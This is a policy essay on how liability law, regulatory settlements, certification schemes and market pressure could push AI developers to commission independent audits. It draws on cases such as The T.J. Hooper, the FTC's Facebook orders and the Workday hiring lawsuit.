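A company without AI insurance must itself pay for every AI lawsuit it loses. Courts can make that risk a reason to audit by treating companies that skipped an assessment or audit as negligent. Courts and regulators can also require a particular company to undergo audits, usually as part of a settlement.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the US east coast when a gale struck off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that heard them took shelter. The two tugs had no working radios, and few tug owners supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the appeals judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He reasoned that careful companies usually do what others in their trade do, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind. Courts,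 he concluded, have the last word on how much caution the law requires.

An AI developer therefore cannot escape liability merely by showing that its competitors skip audits too. In 1947, Hand put the test as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution and

*B* < *PL*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the harm and *P* is the chance of the harm that the precaution would have removed. Suppose a $1 million audit would lower the chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The audit would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skipped it would be negligent.

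Washington State's supreme court reasoned similarly about a skipped medical test in 1974. Barbara Helling had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Her eye doctors had followed their profession's custom of not routinely testing patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court held them negligent because the test was cheap and harmless. Few other courts have followed this decision, since they usually let doctors' customs define proper care. AI developers would benefit if courts deferred to their customs in the same way, as long as hardly any of them commission full audits.

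Someone who sues over a skipped audit also has to show that the audit would have prevented the harm. The developer can reply that an audit lasting a few weeks would have missed the fault, which may well be true of an AAL-1 audit. The case is easier if a statute requires the audit, because many courts treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, and some treat it as negligence in itself, unless the statute rules this out. No well-known US ruling has yet found a company negligent for skipping an independent AI audit.

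### Facebook's assessments

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has imposed outside checks on companies for years. In 2012, it settled charges that Facebook had misled users about who could see their information. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Facebook had to get an outside assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments.

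PwC approved Facebook's privacy controls in each of its first three reports. The third came in 2017, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data on 87 million users, according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of the report. The FTC did not charge Facebook with breaching the order from 2012 to 2018, as the timeline in EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* shows.

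Part of the problem was that these "audits" were attestations, which rely on assertions by the company (Gray, 2018, *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*). If a company asserts that its privacy programme is reasonable, the assessor can end up certifying little more than that assertion. Facebook gave phone makers access to user data if they passed a certification process, but PwC's first report warned that Facebook had shown little evidence of checking what the phone makers told it, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

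After the scandal, with the FTC already investigating Facebook, PwC reached the opposite conclusion. Its report on the period from 2017 to February 2019 found that Facebook had no adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reported that PwC could not complete the work but wrote that it would have judged the controls ineffective.

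Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion, about a month's revenue. The FTC (2019) also rewrote the rules for the assessor:

- The assessor must gather and test its own evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers say.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove it.
- The assessor reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.
- If an incident compromises the data of 500 or more users, Facebook must document it for the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

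Mark Zuckerberg must also certify compliance and can face criminal penalties for a false certificate.

The new assessor did find "several gaps and weaknesses", according to the FTC's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*. In 2023, the FTC used these findings to propose barring the company, by then called Meta, from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. An appeals court later let Meta go ahead with a challenge to the proceeding, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The dispute was continuing in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026). The stricter rules produced more critical findings, but three years after the FTC's proposal, those findings had not led to new restrictions.

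### A target for Meta and a ban for Rite Aid

Meta's settlement over housing advertisements gave its outside reviewer something more definite to check. The US Justice Department had accused the company of using algorithms that showed these advertisements unequally by sex and race. In June 2022, Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the legal maximum, and to drop a tool that looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing audience. It also agreed to build a system that would narrow the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and those who saw it.

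By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the gap by sex to at most 10% for 91.7% of the covered advertisements, and the gap by estimated race or ethnicity to at most 10% for 81% of them. If half the eligible people are women, for example, a gap of at most 10% means that women get roughly 40% to 60% of the views. The consultancy Guidehouse had to verify the results, and the settlement was due to run until June 2026.

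Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system in 2025 by buying advertisements as ordinary customers. It narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. The target counted repeat views by the same person, so Meta could have met it by showing an advertisement ten times to one woman instead of once to ten women. A reviewer who confirmed every figure would not have found this flaw, because it was in the target itself.

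The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of its stores. Over five days, the software issued more than 900 alerts for one person in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. In another case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In December 2023, the FTC accused Rite Aid of failing to test the software's accuracy before using it or to monitor its errors afterwards. The agency treated these failures as an unfair practice, which is close to saying that skipping a risk assessment is itself unlawful. However, the case ended in a settlement, which does not set a binding precedent.

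Rite Aid agreed to stop using the technology for five years and to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had built from them. If it later used a similar system, it would have to assess the risks in writing beforehand, test the system regularly and shut it down if the company could not control the risks. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so nobody will learn whether those assessments would have worked.

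All three settlements came after authorities accused the company of harming people. Agencies can use such settlements to make one company's next product safer, but the settlements do little about companies that nobody has caught.

### Where the AI lawsuits stand

The most closely watched hiring case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers sort job applications. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He sued in 2023, and others have joined him in alleging discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, as well as a claim that its software uses "proxy indicators", such as gaps in employment, to screen out disabled people. Workday called the claims false and said it tests its products rigorously, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California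 Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up this group, arguing that there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored the great majority of them. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes whether they applied to the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features or to nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

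A record of which feature scored which applicant would settle much of this dispute. But in May the court decided that Workday does not control its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data.

The same order contains the most important ruling so far on AI tests as evidence. The plaintiffs wanted Workday's bias-testing data, code and results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that the data had some value as evidence but held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected all of it. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator.

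The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by advertising its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by showing some test data to an outside auditor. Beeler rejected this argument, partly because Workday had not relied on the tests in court. Lin upheld the order in June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a commentary by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs the results.

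In 2024, a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in 2025 and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided what testing the company should have done.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, are suing OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company cut the safety testing of GPT-4o to one week, and that its software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. If the allegations are true, the company's test schedule and logs could be among the strongest evidence against it. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint in another suit, over a 13-year-old girl's use of Google's Gemini, relies on logs from her school laptop, which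 contain Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them.

Records mattered in a case about Tesla's driver-assistance software. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a Florida crash that killed a woman. The evidence included data on what the car had detected. Tesla had said it could not find this data, but an expert recovered it from the car's computer. The jury held Tesla one third responsible and the driver, who had been reaching for his phone, two thirds. Falco and colleagues had predicted such disputes, noting that in medicine, a doctrine of "competent human intervention" has moved liability from device makers to the professionals who use the devices.

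### When an audit becomes evidence

Suppose an auditor tells the vendor of the interview program that the program marks down people who stammer, and fixing it takes six months. Anyone the program rejects during that time can use the audit report to show that the vendor knew about the fault. Without the audit, they would have to find the fault themselves. If the vendor knew and did nothing, a jury may also add punitive damages. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid audits. The law firm Cooley warns developers that the audits Illinois requires could become evidence in litigation and "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege.

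US courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. That rule encourages repairs, but it does not cover an audit done before the accident. Legislators and courts have several other ways to reduce the penalty for looking:

| Remedy | What the company gains | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorney-client privilege | Opponents cannot obtain tests its lawyers designed for legal advice | The people who could act on the results may not see them |
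| Confidentiality | Trade secrets and personal data stay out of public view | The opposing side can still use the audit in court |
| Privilege for companies that fix the fault | Opponents cannot obtain the results of a voluntary test | People already harmed lose evidence |
| Lower fines for prompt disclosure | A regulator waives part of the penalty | Injured people can still sue |
| No-fault compensation | Nobody has to prove it was careless | Careless companies may pay no more than careful ones |

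Privilege does more to keep audit results secret than to make AI safer. Workday kept its protection partly by limiting the results to people who needed them to give legal advice. A company that does the same may keep a fault from the engineers who could correct it. Favro's *AI Governance* contrasts the ruling with one in a copyright case against OpenAI, where the court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and answers because it considered it an ordinary business document. Houston Harbaugh therefore advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from tests for regulators. A company that follows this advice could end up keeping a candid audit secret and publishing a more cautious one.

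US lending law has a better rule. Since 1996, lenders that test themselves for discrimination, for instance by sending in testers who pose as borrowers, have been able to keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs only if they correct any likely violations they find. The protection does not cover a lender's ordinary loan files, so applicants can still look for bias in those. A similar rule for hiring tools would protect the audit but still let plaintiffs examine the log of who was scored and rejected.

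The US Environmental Protection Agency instead waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. The company still has to give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. Unlike privilege, this rewards disclosure, but it only works if the agency is likely enough to catch companies that stay silent.

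No-fault compensation, which Falco and colleagues suggested, goes furthest. Victims would get their money sooner because they would not have to prove fault. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines in roughly this way since the 1980s, funded by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax is the same for every manufacturer, so it gives none of them a reason to be safer than the others. An AI scheme could charge companies more if they have more accidents, as workers' compensation insurers do. But such a scheme would work better for crashes than for hiring, where a rejected applicant may not know that anything went wrong.

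### Harm larger than the company

Liability gives a company no reason to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. If the chance of a disaster is *p*, the harm is *H* and the company is worth *W*, the company's own expected loss is

*p* × min(*H*, *W*)

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $1 billion, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 billion. Economists call a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause judgment-proof. If an audit and the resulting safeguards cost $3 billion and removed the risk, society would gain a net $7 billion, but the developer would be $2 billion worse off and so would not pay for them.

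The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a larger one, courts should make the developer pay for that risk too. In this example, the developer ignores $9 billion of the expected harm. If the same flaw has a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident first, a court could add $18 billion to the damages for that accident, and the developer could afford to pay. However, the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, so the smaller accident would have to cause about $2 billion in harm for the court to award that much. The court would also need an estimate of how likely the disaster had been, and a thorough audit is one of the few sources for one.

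### Protection in return for an audit

Some proposals would reward audited companies with protection from lawsuits. Under early drafts of California's SB 813, in 2025, private bodies licensed by the state would have certified AI models, and developers with a certificate would have had a defence if somebody sued over an injury or damaged property. The strength of such a defence depends on its form. A court may merely presume that the developer took reasonable care, which the person suing can still disprove, or the certificate may end the case.

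Supporters argue that legal protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. If a developer expects to lose $5 million a year in lawsuits and a certificate would halve that, it would save $2.5 million, while an AAL-2 audit might cost about $1 million. Specialists would also set the standard of care in advance, instead of leaving a jury of laypeople to decide after the harm whether the testing was good enough. And if an audit protected a company in court, it would no longer be mainly a source of evidence against the company.

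Opponents reply that injured people would bear the harm from a bad audit, although they did not choose the auditor. Developers would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier, because its certificate would protect them in court. Lawsuits also uncover facts that auditors miss, because each side can demand documents from the other, and a defence that ends cases early would prevent this.

US law on medical devices suggests a compromise. The Food and Drug Administration spends about 1,200 hours on a full review of a high-risk device, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that approval after this review blocks most state lawsuits over the device's safety. The agency has a quicker procedure for devices that resemble older ones. It took about 20 hours on average in 1996, when the court refused to give those devices the same protection. AI law could likewise give no protection for an AAL-1 audit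 and more for the higher levels, but the levels that could justify strong protection do not exist yet.

Congress tried a direct exchange of this kind for security products in the SAFETY Act of 2002. If a company's anti-terrorism technology passes a government review, the company has limited liability after an attack. The company must carry insurance, and it loses the strongest form of protection if it lied to the reviewers. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, MGM Resorts sued more than 1,000 victims, citing the Act because its security contractor had government certification. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so the courts never decided whether the Act covered MGM.

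In both precedents, a government agency does the review, whereas the early version of SB 813 would have given that job to private certifiers. The legislature removed the bill's protection from lawsuits before passing it, so a California developer needs some other incentive to volunteer for an audit.

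## Is market pressure enough without a mandate?

Even without protection from lawsuits, a developer may pay for an audit to win customers. Business customers have the most reason to ask for one. A bank that uses a lending model has to answer to regulators and borrowers if the model goes wrong, so it wants evidence before it signs a contract. Large US companies already routinely ask suppliers of ordinary business software for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls. No general law requires the report, but a supplier without one will struggle to sell to these companies.

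### The case for the market

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that markets can reduce the risks of AI by measuring and pricing them. Brundage and colleagues point out that customers may avoid useful AI if they cannot tell whether it is trustworthy, so a credible audit could bring in sales that a developer would otherwise lose. Investors also have reason to want such proof, because they lose money when a product fails.

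Competition can also push vendors to publish audits. Suppose ten vendors sell interview programs, and each knows how biased its own program is. The vendor with the fairest program publishes an audit. Buyers then think less of the other nine, so the vendor with the second-fairest program publishes too, and so on until only the worst hasn't published. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if buyers notice which vendors haven't published and believe the audits they read.

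Private bodies can often write standards faster than governments. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. The EU's rules for AI hiring tools will not apply until four years later.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, give an older example. US railway companies agreed on standard time zones by themselves, in 1883, and Congress did not write the zones into law until 1918. But every railway gained by keeping the same time as the others, whereas an AI developer can gain by testing less than its rivals. Hadfield and Freedman conclude that private governance cannot work alone. (Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on private verifiers.)

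### What made the UL mark matter

The best-known precedent for private certification is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on electrical goods across the United States. *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, begins with the Chicago World's Fair of 1893. Miles of new electrical wiring ran behind façades of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and issued the policies partly because of his inspections.

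Merrill had already urged his employer, an association of Boston fire insurers, to test electrical equipment before it went on sale, but the association had refused. After the fair, insurers and some equipment makers backed the idea. He began testing in March 1894 with two employees and $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In 1905, UL issued its first label, for a fire extinguisher, and began checking that extinguishers on its list still met the requirements.

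Insurers paid for fires and wanted to know which equipment caused them, so the UL mark did not depend on shoppers comparing certificates. Governments later made certification hard to avoid. In 1988, the US workplace safety regulator formally recognised UL as a testing laboratory (OSHA, 1995). Building codes in nearly every US state require smoke alarms certified to a UL standard, according to UL Standards & Engagement.

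Electric bicycles show how little a standard may achieve without such backing. UL published a standard for their electrical systems in 2020, but sellers of cheap bicycles could ignore it. Battery fires killed six people in New York City in 2022. The next year, the city council unanimously required certification for all powered mobility devices sold, leased or rented in the city, as UL Research Institutes' *129 Years* reports. UL's history is therefore better evidence for private testing than for relying on the market to decide whether products are tested.

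UL Solutions, which now does UL's commercial testing, has started to certify products that contain AI, according to I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Safety Certification Services*. So far, the new certification lacks the backing from insurers and building codes that made the older UL mark powerful.

### What companies have done voluntarily

The ISO/IEC 42001 standard sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and correct problems. An outside certification body checks a company's procedures, returns every year and issues a new certificate every three years. Companies that have held certificates include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and parts of Google and Microsoft. However, the company chooses which products the certificate covers, and the standard sets no limit on what a model may be able to do. A company with good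 procedures on paper could therefore hold a certificate and still release a dangerous model.

Buyers could have a lot of influence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one business function. Some corporate buyers already ask for AI certificates, as Lovable found. Public buyers have asked for less. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies that buy language models to request documents such as a model card, which describes a model and its tests, but it did not tell them to require an independent audit.

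Leading developers also report outside tests when they release models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators who would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before deployment. Anthropic then worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues, who themselves work for evaluation organisations, object that these arrangements still depend on the goodwill of a few companies.

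Two scorecards let outsiders compare developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices. The table combines the two but omits Alibaba and Midjourney from the first and Alibaba and Z.ai from the second.

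| Company | Sells mainly to businesses? | Transparency, 2024 | Transparency, 2025 | Safety rank among nine, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | Yes | 64 | 95 | Not graded |
| Writer | Yes | 56 | 72 | Not graded |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | 75 | 66 | Not graded |
| Anthropic | Mixed | 51 | 46 | 1 |
| Google | Mixed | 47 | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | 41 | 39 | Not graded |
| OpenAI | Mixed | 49 | 35 | 2 |
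| DeepSeek | No | Not scored | 32 | 8 |
| Meta | No | 60 | 31 | 4 |
| Mistral | Mixed | 55 | 18 | 9 |
| xAI | No | Not scored | 14 | 7 |

The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, but that exaggerates the decline because the researchers changed many of the questions and four companies new to the index averaged only about 22. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49. Some companies did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

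The three most transparent companies sell mainly to businesses, which is what we would expect if market pressure encouraged disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four business-focused companies earned, on average, about five times as many points as the others on questions about how they built their models. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and the other three may have fewer secrets to protect than the developers of the most capable models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to each company's own priorities, not to industry-wide incentives. Disclosing little has not driven away all customers either, since xAI and Midjourney stayed in business with scores of 14.

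Only seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 index submitted reports on their own models, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave no company more than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where a C is worth 2. All three scores were within 0.1 points of those from the previous December. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades are expert judgements, and eWeek cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model works.

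The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks, but that the first four had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement. The index only used evidence up to early June, so it did not cover Anthropic's later decision to pause general releases of new advanced models.

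### Where the market fails

Customers pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model is accurate and keeps the bank's data secure. It has little reason to pay for proof that the model would not help somebody make a biological weapon, because most of the victims would be strangers. An employer has less reason than the rejected applicants to care whether an interview program treats people fairly.

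Even a buyer who cares may not be able to tell a good audit from a bad one. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, outsiders have no independent way to distinguish developers with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the market for second-hand cars to show how this kind of ignorance can drive good products out of a market, and the same can happen to good audits.

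Suppose a thorough audit costs a vendor $1 million and saves its customers $1.5 million, while a shallow audit costs $100,000 and saves them $150,000. Vendors get the same certificate either way. If half the vendors choose each kind, customers will pay $825,000 more for any certified product, which is the average saving. A vendor with a thorough audit therefore loses $175,000, while one with a shallow audit gains $725,000.

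Vendors switch to shallow audits, and customers learn to pay less for the certificate. Eventually, every audit is shallow and the certificate adds only $150,000 to the price. A vendor that bought a thorough audit would then lose $850,000, so nobody buys one any more, even though it was worth more than it cost.

Grading audits with a common scale, such as the AI Assurance Levels, could prevent this by letting customers pay more for thorough ones. But somebody would have to check the grades, or vendors would claim a high grade for shallow work.

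A company can also shop for a lenient auditor. Suppose each of three auditors, working independently, has a 30% chance of wrongly approving an unsafe system. If the company hires all three and publishes only the most favorable result, it gets an approval for an unsafe system about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this shopping.

Competition over release dates discourages audits even when both competitors would benefit from them. In the next example, a thorough audit delays a release by two months and gains the developer extra trust worth $50 million. A developer that releases two months before its rival takes $200 million of the rival's business. The table shows one developer's gain or loss.

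| | Rival waits for its audit | Rival releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer waits for its audit | +$50 million | −$150 million |
| Developer releases at once | +$200 million | $0 |

The developer earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore skip the audit and gain nothing, although each would have gained $50 million if both had waited. A mandate could solve this problem if it covered both companies.

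There are signs of such pressure in practice. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* from the same month lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety documentation about six weeks later.

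Some developers have few customers who could demand an audit. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. Developers that let anyone download a model's weights have no contract with most of the people who use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that self-regulation cannot reach models released this way, and that a voluntary standard binds only the companies that sign it.

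Finally, a company can commission a good audit and ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic have made changes after voluntary reviews, but they were free not to. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluations depend entirely on regulations that require companies to act on worrying results, which goes too far given those changes.

### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a system that falls between voluntary audits and ordinary regulation. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies have no democratic authority to decide which risks the public should accept.

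Under their plan, the government sets the outcome and licenses private regulators to achieve it. For hiring tools, it might make the four-fifths rule for selection rates compulsory. Every vendor would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. One regulator might test the training data, and another might sample real decisions. The government would check the results and could suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients missed the target.

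The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because all of them must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in better testing tools. A company could also use one regulator in several countries if each country had licensed that regulator, so governments would not have to agree on identical rules.

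US workplace safety rules already work somewhat like this. The regulator recognises about 20 private laboratories, which compete to test electrical equipment and other products, and specifies which standards they may use. One of these laboratories, UL, was recognised in 1988 for five years, after which it had to apply for renewal.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the policy analyst Dean Ball's proposal for a voluntary system, in which developers would submit to private regulators in return for protection from some lawsuits. To keep the regulators independent, it suggests making their employees sell any shares in AI companies and limiting how many employees may come from the industry. But if developers can choose to have no private regulator, a strict one can lose clients even without a lenient competitor. In *Three Notes on Dean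 Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht worries that the government's own ability to oversee AI could wither.

Legislators have begun to adopt parts of the idea. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five private verifiers, whose findings companies could use as evidence in civil cases. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed by a licensed verifier every six months.

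### Does competition make private regulators better?

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under most of these plans developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. It favors requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead.

Research on other industries supports the objection. Victor Bennett and colleagues studied about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found in 2013 that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Drivers wanted to pass and could take their business elsewhere. In 2011, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as the credit-rating agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals issued more generous ratings that were worse at predicting default. Neither study was a randomised experiment, but in both markets more competition was associated with more lenient assessments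 rather than better ones.

Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators may help their clients cheat. They cite the rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the US aviation regulator's reliance on Boeing to certify parts of the 737 MAX, and they blame weak government oversight in both cases. They propose checking outcomes to address this, and they expect private regulators to report competitors that cheat.

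How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model in which regulators choose between thorough and shallow work, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how safely to behave. In this model, two payment schemes produce opposite results.

Suppose thorough work costs a regulator $1 million more than shallow work. If the government pays a bounty only for catching unsafe companies, a thorough regulator that deters its clients from unsafe behaviour catches nobody and earns no bounty to cover the extra $1 million. Regulators therefore choose shallow work, and companies stop being careful. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators even when they catch nobody, unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught.

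A thorough regulator that is paid $3 million keeps $2 million after its extra costs. If a shallow regulator's clients behave unsafely and the government has a chance *q* of discovering it, the shallow regulator can expect to keep $3 million × (1 − *q*). Thorough work pays better only if *q* is more than one third, so the government still needs enough expertise to find what the private regulators missed.

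In the model, this arrangement also balances safety against overregulation better than direct government regulation does. But the model assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than there are at the frontier. It also assumes that thorough regulators detect danger well enough to deter their clients.

Regulatory markets look more promising for hiring tools than for frontier models. With hiring tools, a government can measure selection rates, and supervising ten private regulators is easier than supervising a thousand vendors. At the frontier, the government would save little effort by supervising five regulators instead of six developers. It also cannot wait for a biological attack to measure the outcome. Hadfield and Clark suggest having a group of experts judge whether a private regulator's methods justify "high confidence" that a model is safe from this kind of misuse. The government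 would then depend on the same scarce expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

### Purchasing rules and mandates that copy the leaders

A government can require audits of the AI it buys without regulating everybody else. US federal agencies have long done this for cloud computing through the FedRAMP programme, which usually requires an accredited outside assessor to examine a service's security. Many suppliers have taken part because they want federal contracts. A public buyer of AI could specify an assurance level, reserve the right to see the full report and refuse auditors who have done poor work, all terms that no small customer could demand alone.

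The rule should apply to a particular use of a model. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that both drafts emails and screens job applicants, where only the screening may need outside verification. They add that a finding about one version or setting should not automatically apply to another. This limit would stop a vendor from using one favourable audit to sell the model for every purpose.

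Purchasing rules do not affect a developer that does not want government business. Buyers may also want fewer safeguards. In early 2026, the US Defense Department broke with Anthropic after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

Legislators can instead write leading companies' practices into law, as California did when it required large developers to publish safety frameworks. The leaders can comply at little extra cost, and rivals can no longer gain an advantage over them by skipping this work. But if companies expect legislators to copy what they do, they have a reason to promise less. A law based on developers' pause pledges as they stood in mid-2026 would have been weaker than one based on earlier versions.

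Opponents fear that such mandates will entrench large companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for one with $10 million. Europe's privacy law offers some evidence of this. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that after the law took effect in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the supplier market became more concentrated. BSA, a software trade association, also warned that California's SB 813 could favour particular testing methods too early and make people expect a state-approved verifier even where another check would work better.

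A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois spares small companies the cost of an audit but also exempts well-funded start-ups. Legislators could close that gap by basing the duty to audit on a model's capabilities and subsidising audits for companies with little revenue. Small vendors may not be better off without a mandate. If ten large customers each demand their own $50,000 audit, a vendor pays $500,000. A rule requiring all ten to accept one $200,000 report would save the vendor $300,000.
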